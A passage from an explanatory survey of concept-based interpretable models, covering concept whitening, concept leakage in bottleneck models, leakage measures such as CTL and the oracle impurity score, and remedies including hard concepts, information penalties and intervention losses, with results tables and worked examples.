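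Chen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness with the example of "airplane" and "sky", and suggested grouping related concepts so that only the groups have to be uncorrelated. They also aligned "cold" and "warm" together, which are hardly independent, but showed only the top images for those concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe the assumption that concepts are independent as a weakness of supervised concept models more generally. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) proposes a fairer test of purity that allows for real correlations. It compares how well a learned concept predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them. By that standard, the "beak" axis above is impure because it predicts feathers better than the true beak label does.

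### Later variants

Medical images pose a related problem, because one picture often shows several concepts, with no boxes marking where each one is. Hou, Xu and Chen (2024), in *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, train a separate classifier on the concept labels, use it to find the region where each concept appears, and then align each axis using only that region. They tested this on two sets of skin images, Derm7pt with 12 concepts and SkinCon with 22. The table gives the diagnostic AUC in percent.

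| Model | Derm7pt | SkinCon |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 89.5 | 80.9 |
| Original concept whitening | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| With concept regions | 88.6 | 80.5 |
| Best of six other concept-based models | 85.6 | 75.9 |

On Derm7pt the original method lost three points, so replacing the layer can reduce performance. Both versions beat the other concept-based models, most of them bottleneck designs, but this partly compares a layer that passes on all its information with models that don't. Using the regions in place of whole images raised the diagnosis AUC by 1.6 points, but random regions gave half of that gain. Hou and colleagues plan to loosen the constraints for correlated concepts next.

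Researchers have extended concept whitening from images to graph neural networks, here with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. *Graph Concept Whitening*, a chapter in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), aligns axes with properties of molecules, for use in drug discovery. Joseph, Kiem and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds*, applied the method to 33,520 simulated crystals. The first task was to identify how a crystal's layers are stacked, with three angles between atoms as the concepts. The whitened network was 84.94% accurate and the batch-normalised one 85.58%. The whitened network was more accurate when they corrupted the concept values with extreme noise (about 72% against 68%) or trained on half the data (84% against 79%), but wrong task labels reduced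 the accuracy of both equally.

The second task, predicting a crystal's magnetic ordering from nine concepts, went less well. Test accuracy reached 82.6%, but between 73% and 91% of the crystals of each stacking type are classed as non-magnetic, so a model that always answered "non-magnetic" might score nearly as high. Joseph and colleagues measured alignment by R², the share of a concept's variation that an axis accounts for. It was about 0.6 for the simplest concepts, the counts of certain electrons, with signs of overfitting, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best of the concepts describing magnetic coupling between atoms. Those included the coupling between nearest neighbours, the sum of the couplings within a layer and the sum of all couplings. Because some of these quantities are partly sums of others, they are bound to be correlated, and uncorrelated axes cannot all align closely with them, which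 may explain some of the low R² values.

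## Concept leakage: what it is, how it arises and how it is measured

A concept value in a bottleneck model can carry information that its name does not mention, just as the whitened "beak" axis revealed whether a bird had feathers. This can happen even when every concept prediction is right. Suppose a model has to tell ravens from crows using the single concept "wing is black", and its photographs show equal numbers of each species, all with black wings. If the concept predictor outputs 0.9 for every raven and 0.7 for every crow, the label predictor can identify every bird correctly by answering "raven" whenever the value is above 0.8.

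Both values round to 1, so concept accuracy is 100%. Task accuracy is also 100%, even though black wings cannot distinguish the two species. A birdwatcher looks at a crow, sees that its wing is black and replaces 0.7 with 1. The model's prediction changes from "crow" to "raven". If she corrects the value for every photograph, the model predicts "raven" every time and task accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although she entered only true values.

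Leakage is information in a predicted concept value that the concept's true value does not contain. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, which is 1 bit for two equally likely species. The mutual information I(z; y) is the average amount by which knowing z reduces that uncertainty. The true concept c is 1 for every bird, so I(c; y) = 0 bits. The predicted value ĉ identifies the species, so I(ĉ; y) = 1 bit. The leakage is the difference, 1 bit.

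*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a concept value carries extra information about the answer, as the wing value does here. In interconcept leakage, it carries extra information about other concepts. The wing value would do that if it were 0.9 for birds with shaggy throats and 0.7 for birds with smooth ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes the two forms as I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y) and I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ), but disputes that all leakage is harmful.

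Definitions of leakage vary. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(y; x | c) > 0, which means that the input contains information about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide. This condition holds for the crows and ravens before anyone trains a model, because it describes a gap in the concept set. The size of that gap limits how much information about the answer the model's concept values can add to the true concepts.

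### Why soft values carry extra information

A concept predictor learns a boundary between inputs with and without the concept, and its probability usually rises with distance from that boundary. Two inputs on the same side can therefore get different probabilities for reasons unrelated to the concept. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points in a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present only in the upper two clusters. The clusters at −2 and 1 have task label 0 and those at −1 and 2 have task label 1, so knowing whether the concept is present does not help to predict the label.

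The best straight boundary for the concept is the horizontal line at height 0. If the logit equals the height, the centres of the four clusters get the probabilities 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and a label predictor can infer the label from which of the four it receives. In Lockhart and colleagues' test, task accuracy was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with hard values, no better than guessing.

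Margeloiu had attributed leakage to joint training and had suggested keeping the task labels out of the concept predictor's training. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether sequential training, which does this, is enough to prevent leakage. Their task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using the concepts "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were absent from every image and irrelevant to the task. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, accuracy should have been 50%, but the label predictor reached 69% from the soft concept values.

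The outputs still followed the general shape of the digits. The images' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most, had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" output and −0.67 with the "is 5" output. That component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test with 3s and 4s removed and got 67.3% accuracy from soft values and 50.5% from hard ones. When they left the 3s and 4s in, the true concepts determined whether a digit was odd or even for about two digits in ten, and the other eight had to be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from those concepts was about 60%. Hard values reached 59.6% and soft values 64.2%.

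This can happen even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept as whether an image lay on a given side of a random plane in the space of pixel values. They again trained models sequentially to predict whether the digit was even, with ten runs for each number of concepts.

| Random concepts | Accuracy from hard values (%) | Accuracy from soft values (%) |
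|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network trained directly on the pixels reached 99%. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that even hard concepts can leak, but this stretches the term. If a random plane separates some even digits from odd ones, the true value of that concept already carries information about parity, and a hard value that matches it adds none. The leakage is the gap between the columns, which grows from 3 to 14 points. The hard column shows that a hundred meaningless concepts can support fairly accurate predictions, so task accuracy is weak evidence that a concept set makes sense.

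Hard values can leak information when the concept predictor makes mistakes. If it gave ravens 0.9 and crows 0.4, rounding would produce 1 and 0, and the wing value would still identify the species. But half of the concept predictions would be wrong, so the problem would show up in concept accuracy. With soft values, the model can separate the species while every prediction is correct after rounding.

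The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another synthetic task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that a network given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy. A sequential bottleneck reached 95.9% when its concept predictor output unbounded scores, and 89.5% when it converted such scores to probabilities. They warn against treating the usefulness of a predicted concept value as evidence about the concept itself. For example, a predicted probability of increased tremor could be highly indicative of Parkinson's disease even if tremor and Parkinson's are not strongly correlated in the data.

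### What joint training and missing concepts add

Under sequential training, leakage is a by-product of how the concept predictor represents its inputs. Joint training rewards leakage because telling the species apart can reduce the task loss by more than it increases the weighted concept loss, as in the example with logits of 3 for crows and 5 for ravens. If the label predictor identifies the species with near certainty, the values 0.9 and 0.7 lower the total loss for any λ below about 3, and the values 0.99 and 0.95 do so for any λ below about 22. A larger λ shrinks the differences between values but does not necessarily remove them.

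The reward is greatest when the concept set omits something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random numbers and defined one concept for each, "the number is positive". The answer was whether at least two of the three were positive, and the model's input was seven quantities computed from the numbers. They then dropped the third concept. If the two remaining concepts agree, they settle the answer, and if they disagree, it is a coin toss. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75%, with an AUC of 0.875, and a network given the two true concepts scored exactly that. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the ceiling at about 83%, which is too high.)

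A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy was above 90% for every λ up to 0.1, but a large λ reduced it significantly. Each of the two concept values carried information about the missing concept, predicting it with an AUC of about 0.75, where a value without leakage would give 0.5.

Leakage occurred even when the bottleneck contained all three concepts, so the model could do the task without it. Each unit's value predicted the other two concepts with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts were independent in the data. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried two named units plus a third, unlabelled unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It didn't do so consistently across runs, and the named units still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of nearly 0.7.

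They suggest that the gap between soft and hard accuracy can be a useful diagnostic. In an invented fruit market, people buy only acidic grapefruit and small apples. The concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" do not predict sales, since about half of each kind sells. The more specific concepts "is acidic grapefruit" and "is small apple" predict sales perfectly.

### Measures of leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as

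Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

The surplus is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the ravens and crows and at least 0.15 for Mahinpei and colleagues' two-concept model. The measure is easy to interpret, but a leaky model that makes many other mistakes can stay below the ceiling and score zero.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure information instead of accuracy:

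I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the uncertainty about the answer given the true concepts, minus the uncertainty given both the true concepts and the predicted values. For the ravens and crows it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict y from ĉ and c together. Each classifier's average negative log probability for the correct answer estimates the corresponding entropy.

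They tested the estimate on synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts, while others affected only the simulated concept predictions and the answer. As they moved features from the second group to the first, the estimate fell in nearly all settings, as it should. The results depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable, while random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for true information. In a preliminary test on jointly trained bottleneck models, the estimate fell as λ rose. These tests, none of which used real data, are better evidence that the estimate moves in the right direction than that its size is accurate.

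Parisini and colleagues score each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

and their interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Both scores range from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts. The wing value has a CTL of 1 − 0 = 1, the maximum. The scores compare only amounts of information, so CTL is zero if a concept predictor loses legitimate information through ordinary errors and gains the same amount through leakage.

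The purity test from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* is called the oracle impurity score, and it concerns only information about other concepts. For each pair, a small neural network tries to predict concept j from the model's value for concept i, and its AUC goes into a table π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), holds the AUCs obtained from the true value of concept i. With k concepts, the score is

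OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. Applying the formula to the AUCs that Mahinpei and colleagues report gives about 0.25 for their three-concept model and 0.22 for the model with a missing concept. The second model leaked far more of what the task required, but the score covers only concepts in the concept set, so it cannot register leakage about a concept that nobody listed.

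A related measure, the niche impurity score, measures information spread over several units. For each concept, it excludes the units most closely associated with the concept and measures how well the remaining units predict it. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a score of 0.5 means no impurity and a score of 1 means that concept information is dispersed across many units.

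Parisini and colleagues use an intervention score as their benchmark. They replace all of a model's concept values with the true ones, measure its task accuracy, and subtract this from the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concepts from the start. This separates the harm done by leakage from the limits of the concept set.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose the model also has the concept "throat is shaggy", true of ravens and false of crows, and predicts it correctly, but its label predictor still uses only the wing value.

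| Measure | "Wing is black" alone | With "throat is shaggy" added |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus accuracy | 0.5 | 0 |
| I(y; ĉ given c) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| CTL | 1 | 0.5 |
| ICL | – | 1 |
| Oracle impurity score | – | 0.5 |
| Intervention score | 0 | 0.5 |

(The true wing concept never varies here, which leaves a few terms undefined. The table counts them as zero.)

With the throat concept added, the true concepts determine the species, so surplus accuracy and I(y; ĉ | c) are zero for any model. Yet the wing value still distinguishes ravens from crows, and correcting it still turns every crow into a raven. The same applies to CUB, where the class-level concepts always identify the species. Measures that compare a model with the full set of true concepts can't detect leakage there, but CTL can. The intervention score instead misses leakage when wing is the only concept. It is zero in that case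 because the 50% accuracy after correction is the best any predictor could achieve with that concept.

### Do the scores predict what happens under correction?

Parisini and colleagues first compared pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy on three datasets. TabularToy uses the same three-number task as Mahinpei and colleagues, and dSprites and 3dshapes consist of computer-generated pictures of simple shapes.

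| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logits, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

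In the last pair, both models were perfect on the test set, but one lost 67 points of accuracy when it was given the true concepts. Concept accuracy and task accuracy did not reveal this problem. CTL and ICL correctly identified the leakier model in each pair, whereas the oracle impurity score varied too much between repeated measurements to distinguish the two models.

They then trained at least 60 models per dataset, varying λ and the form of the concept values, and correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. The two real datasets were CUB and HAM10K, which has skin-lesion images and 18 concepts. Each synthetic dataset had two versions, one with weakly related or independent concepts and one with strongly related concepts.

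| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly related | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

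CTL had the strongest support, with a correlation that was statistically significant on all eight datasets and higher than the oracle impurity score's on each. Parisini and colleagues say that both of their scores outperform the older one throughout, but ICL was slightly behind it on three datasets and reached significance on only five. On HAM10K, CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the intervention score. The correlations are across whole models that differ mainly in λ and in the form of their concept values, so they do not test Parisini and colleagues' suggestion that the scores for single concepts indicate how risky it is to correct each one.

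They also checked models that combined independent training with hard concepts, which should not leak at all. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, but the oracle impurity score was about as high as for models with substantial leakage on the same datasets. The niche impurity score was also high for the hard models, and it tended to fall as leakage rose. Neither impurity score shows whether a concept value depends on the right part of the input, a separate problem that *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) examines.

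### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to study what makes leakage worse. As expected, both scores fell as concept supervision became stronger (larger λ), but they levelled off above zero. From a λ of about 10, training sometimes failed. On TabularToy, only three of five runs reached 90% task accuracy at each λ of 10, 20 and 50, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again.

Leakage also depends on the form of the concept values. A yes-or-no concept needs only two values, but a logit can take any real value, so it can carry extra information. Models that passed on logits had a higher minimum level of leakage than those that passed on probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. When λ was very small, both kinds of model leaked heavily.

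Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On CUB, keeping only 22 of the 112 concepts reduced the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts from 100% to 83.6%. Removing concepts hardly changed the bottleneck models' accuracy when λ was low, because leaked information compensated for the missing concepts, but it reduced their accuracy when λ was high. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the grade value also encodes clues about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly changes the model's hidden estimate of spread.

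The label predictor itself can cause leakage if it is too simple for the task. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of "bill is red" and "belly is white" is true. No linear predictor can compute that from the true values. But joint training could arrive at these concept values:

| True concepts | Predicted values | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 |
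| Exactly one | 0.95 for the true one, 0.45 for the other | 1.40 |

Every value rounds correctly, and a linear predictor can now answer "yes" whenever the sum exceeds 1.25. Each value now also depends on the other concept, which is interconcept leakage. A linear label predictor is easy to read, but using one for a task like this hides the complexity in the concept values.

In Parisini and colleagues' experiments, a linear label predictor on a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, and a high λ generally did not compensate. However, in one of their three tasks, the modified TabularToy, they define the answer as "yes" when the third concept and at least one of the others are true. A linear predictor with weights 1, 1 and 2 can compute this exactly, but theirs reached only 68.7% on the true concepts, so something other than the nonlinearity may have contributed to that result.

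Missing concepts and an overly simple label predictor both produce low accuracy from true concepts and high leakage scores. To tell these causes apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors of increasing complexity on the true concepts. If even the most flexible one is inaccurate, the concept set is probably incomplete.

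## Ways to remove leakage, and whether all leakage is harmful

Methods for removing leakage can either stop the label predictor from learning to use the extra information in concept values or train the concept predictor not to encode that information. Either way, the model loses information it was using, which usually lowers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. Researchers now disagree about whether some leakage is worth keeping for this reason.

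### Hard concepts

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train the label predictor only on true concepts, which are 0s and 1s. When the model is in use, it draws 200 sets of 0s and 1s according to its concept probabilities, rather than rounding them, then runs the label predictor on each set and averages the answers. A wing probability of 0.9 therefore still has a slightly different effect from one of 0.7. But the label predictor never saw such values in training, so it cannot have learned that 0.7 means "crow".

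Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones. Havasi and colleagues blame missing concepts and also a weakness in the usual concept predictor, which treats the concepts as independent of each other once it has seen the input. Suppose a blurry animal has either fur or scales, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. A quarter of the draws will then have both and another quarter neither, so half of the sets describe impossible animals. Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, each from the input and the concepts already drawn:

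p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can give "scales" a probability near zero. Correcting a concept also affects the concepts drawn before it. If a user sets "scales" to 1, the model weights each draw by the probability it would have given that value, so draws with "fur" get almost no weight.

They tested this on CUB and on records of 17,289 hospital patients. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15 using 22 concepts they defined themselves, such as "severe fever". Their concept accuracy is stricter than usual, because an input counts as correct only if every concept is predicted correctly. All figures are percentages.

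| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, score | Birds, all concepts | Birds, species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

On the bird data, using hard concepts made species predictions about three points less accurate than those of the best soft model, and the autoregressive version narrowed the gap to one point. The autoregressive version took about five times as long to train on the bird data and seven times as long on the hospital records. When a program replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the hard models improved, while the sequential and joint soft models got worse.

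The concept column for the birds is weaker evidence than it looks. The hard model and the independent soft model train their concept predictors with the same loss, so leakage can't explain the gap between 68.0% and 48.1%. Training length may explain it, since Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60. The autoregressive model's 81.4% is almost the same as its species accuracy, which is what class-level labels would produce, because once the first few concepts suggest a species, the model can fill in the rest from memory.

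Lockhart and colleagues keep soft values but compute them with Monte Carlo dropout, running the network many times with random units switched off. They report that the resulting predictions contain no leaked information.

### Penalising what a concept value encodes

Hard concepts restrict what the label predictor receives but leave the concept predictor unchanged. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to an earlier stage, the concept loss. That loss trains each unit's value zⱼ to predict concept j but doesn't penalise any other information zⱼ carries. A value that encoded the whole photograph would satisfy it, provided the concept could be read off. In statistical terms, the loss makes zⱼ sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

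This also makes corrections ill-defined. If a black wing can produce a logit of 3 on a crow and 5 on a raven, no single value means "wing is black". Converting a probability of 1 back to a logit doesn't help, because the result is infinite. In practice, researchers follow Koh and colleagues and insert the 95th percentile of the unit's outputs for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

The remedy is to penalise I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information that the value carries about the input once the true concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues give each unit a target tⱼ, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its output z̄ⱼ. Under these choices the penalty becomes a squared distance, and training minimises

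L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C(j) + (γ/2) Σⱼ (z̄ⱼ − tⱼ)²

A raven at 5 now adds 2γ to the loss, and a raven at 3 adds nothing. The noise makes smaller differences, such as the gap between 2.9 and 3.1, hard to use because it moves each value by about 1 at random.

To test this, they withheld some of each dataset's attributes from the concept set. They then trained classifiers to recover the withheld attributes and measured how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about them, beyond the reduction from the true concepts. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, CIFAR-10 has small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 has photographs of animals. Each cell gives this further reduction as a percentage, first for an ordinary bottleneck and then for one with the strongest penalty.

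| Dataset | Leakage | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 → 17.6 | 84.8 → 84.8 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 → 2.4 | 96.3 → 95.8 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 → 0.7 | 98.1 → 97.6 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

In the first two datasets, the task is to name the object's shape, and the concepts contain little information about it. The autoregressive hard model scored only 24.2% and 29.7% there, so nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's success came from leakage, even though its concept accuracy was perfect. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the accuracy their method loses shouldn't count against it because that accuracy came from outside the concepts. On the photographs, the penalty lowered accuracy by two to four points. On CIFAR-10, it did so while removing hardly any leakage.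 Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage remains difficult for varied images.

Their measure can also miss a lot of leakage. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the model still identified every shape correctly. The classifiers tested only for floor and wall colours, so they would not have detected information about shape.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* applies a similar penalty, but to all the information the concept values carry about the input. It adds β · I(x; ĉ) to the usual losses. I(x; ĉ) is the sum of the excess information, I(x; ĉ | c), and the legitimate information, I(ĉ; c), so the penalty partly works against the concept loss. For example, if half of the photographs show a black wing, a perfect hard value for "wing is black" incurs a penalty of one bit here and zero under Almudévar and colleagues' version. A second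 variant replaces the estimate of I(x; ĉ) with a term based on the entropy of the concept values.

Unlike the other remedies, the penalty appeared to cause almost no loss of accuracy. Species accuracy for a joint soft model on CUB rose from 70.8% to 72.7%, and task accuracy on aPY, a set of everyday objects with labelled attributes, rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. Results on AwA2 were mixed, with one hard model dropping from 83.6% to 82.3%. The oracle impurity score of the joint soft model on CUB fell from 0.047 to 0.020.

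It is less clear that the gains came from removing leakage. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 left species accuracy between 72.2% and 72.9%, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* calls the comparison inconclusive. In some cases the unpenalised models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. The paper attributes this to ordinary bottlenecks compressing indiscriminately and discarding useful features. The impurity score is also weak evidence, because it was high even for an independently trained hard model (3.8), as it was in Parisini and colleagues' tests. Training length also affected accuracy more than the penalty did. Ten times as many passes raised the ordinary model from 70.8% to 79.5%, although the penalised models stayed slightly ahead, at about 81%.

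### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't claim that leakage is always harmless. The argument starts from the premise that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. Havasi and colleagues had proposed a way to express this as a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is 1 if the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer, and 0 if they contain none of it, as with "wing is black" for ravens and crows.

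Espinosa Zarlenga next argues that a model whose values carry only the true concepts cannot make up for information missing from those concepts. On CUB with 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies showing that people are unwilling to give up that much accuracy for interpretability, and concludes that a practical model needs a way to carry the missing information.

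This uses "leakage" broadly, because the hybrid's extra information passes through a side channel and need not be in the named values at all. Much of the evidence that leakage is useful is therefore evidence that side channels are useful, and someone could accept it while still wanting each named value to be free of leakage.

The claim that the extra information can be harmless rests on separating it from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga splits the representation of concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is "benign" if two conditions hold approximately:

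- Sufficiency: I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c), so the residuals contain whatever the concepts omit.
- Localisation: I(y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, all other representations) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | all other concepts), so the overwritten part contributes what the true concept would.

In the raven and crow example, a benign model could output 1 for every wing and keep the species in a separate unit. Correcting the wing value would then no longer make the model predict "raven" for crows.

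To obtain such models, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term, L_int, which is the task loss after replacing every named concept with its true value. At that point the label predictor has only c and R to work with, so the lowest loss it can reach is

H(y | c, R) = H(y | c) − I(y; R | c)

The model cannot change H(y | c), so lowering the loss means putting more of the information about y that c lacks into R. The proof assumes that corrections leave R unchanged and that the label predictor is flexible enough.

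L_int does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation emerges because neural networks favour simple solutions, and reading a concept from the unit that always holds its true value is simpler than storing it again elsewhere. In one test, a network trained with L_int but without any concept loss still had 22 units that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. With 22 concepts, several designs that had not responded to corrections, including the 500-unit hybrid, did respond once L_int had a large weight.

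### When correcting some concepts makes the answer worse

L_int measures the loss only after every concept has been corrected. A person using the model will usually check a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga, define the harm from correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = (average task loss after correcting S) − (average task loss with no corrections)

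so that a positive value means the true information made the model worse. They prove that localisation can hold exactly, and sufficiency almost exactly, while this harm is as large as one likes.

To illustrate their construction, let c be a named concept and u a factor missing from the concept set, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the answer be y = c + 11u. The concept predictor is wrong on 1 in 100 inputs. An unnamed unit z stores 1 if the *predicted* concept differs from u and 0 if they match, rather than storing u itself. The label predictor recovers u by comparing z with the predicted concept.

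Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0 for the concept on an input with c = 1 and u = 0, where y = 1. The predicted concept matches u, so z = 0. Because the predicted concept also equals z, the label predictor computes u = 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, it no longer equals z, so the label predictor computes u = 1 and outputs 12, which is off by 11. Such corrections raise the average squared error over all inputs from 0.01 to 1.21, although z lacks only 0.08 of the one bit of information that the concept omits.

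The harm can be "as large as one likes" only in absolute terms, because replacing 11 with a bigger number also spreads out the answers. Relative to the variance of the answers, the harm is about 4% in this example and can't exceed four times the concept predictor's error rate in the general construction. This relative harm disappears as sufficiency becomes exact. The label predictor in the example also never trained on corrected values, so the proof concerns the two conditions and does not show that L_int fails. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that no property of the concept representations alone can make a model correctable, because the label predictor may ignore or misuse them.

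Verghese and colleagues tested L_int on hybrid models trained with 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 raised the task loss by 0.0198 on average without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. Even with L_int, 91.2% of the orders included a point where the model did worse than with no corrections. Corrections did more harm when the concept set left more of the task unexplained.

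They then added a second term, L_mono, which penalises each correction that increases the loss:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting S and one more concept − loss after correcting S)

Training samples the sets and the extra concept at random. It also blocks this term from changing the concept predictor, which could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concept predictions worse. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and the average of the largest harm along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy barely changed (77.9% with neither term, 78.2% with L_int and 78.1% with both). Concept error rose slightly, from a mean squared error of 0.141 with neither term to 0.146 with both.

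An order counts as harmful if it increases the loss at all, so 91.2% sounds worse than it is. If the loss is the usual negative log probability, an increase of 0.0054 multiplies the model's probability for the right species by about 0.995. But these figures are averages over many photographs and can hide larger errors on individual ones. Another limitation, which Verghese and colleagues acknowledge, is that the orders were random, whereas a person would choose which concepts to check.

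Correcting only some of the concepts can make the label prediction worse, even when the concept set is complete. If somebody corrects "wing is black" but leaves a related concept at its wrong value, the label predictor receives a combination that no bird has and that may never have appeared in training. The autoregressive model is partly protected against this, because correcting one concept changes the probabilities of the others.

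### Whether people can still read a leaky model

A common objection to leakage is that the named concepts no longer explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga says this can't be falsified unless critics define interpretability. By the usual measures, the 500-unit hybrid trained with L_int looks no worse than the independently trained model, with a concept AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species in the two models' label predictors. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models trained from different random starts (4.5). The hybrid trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

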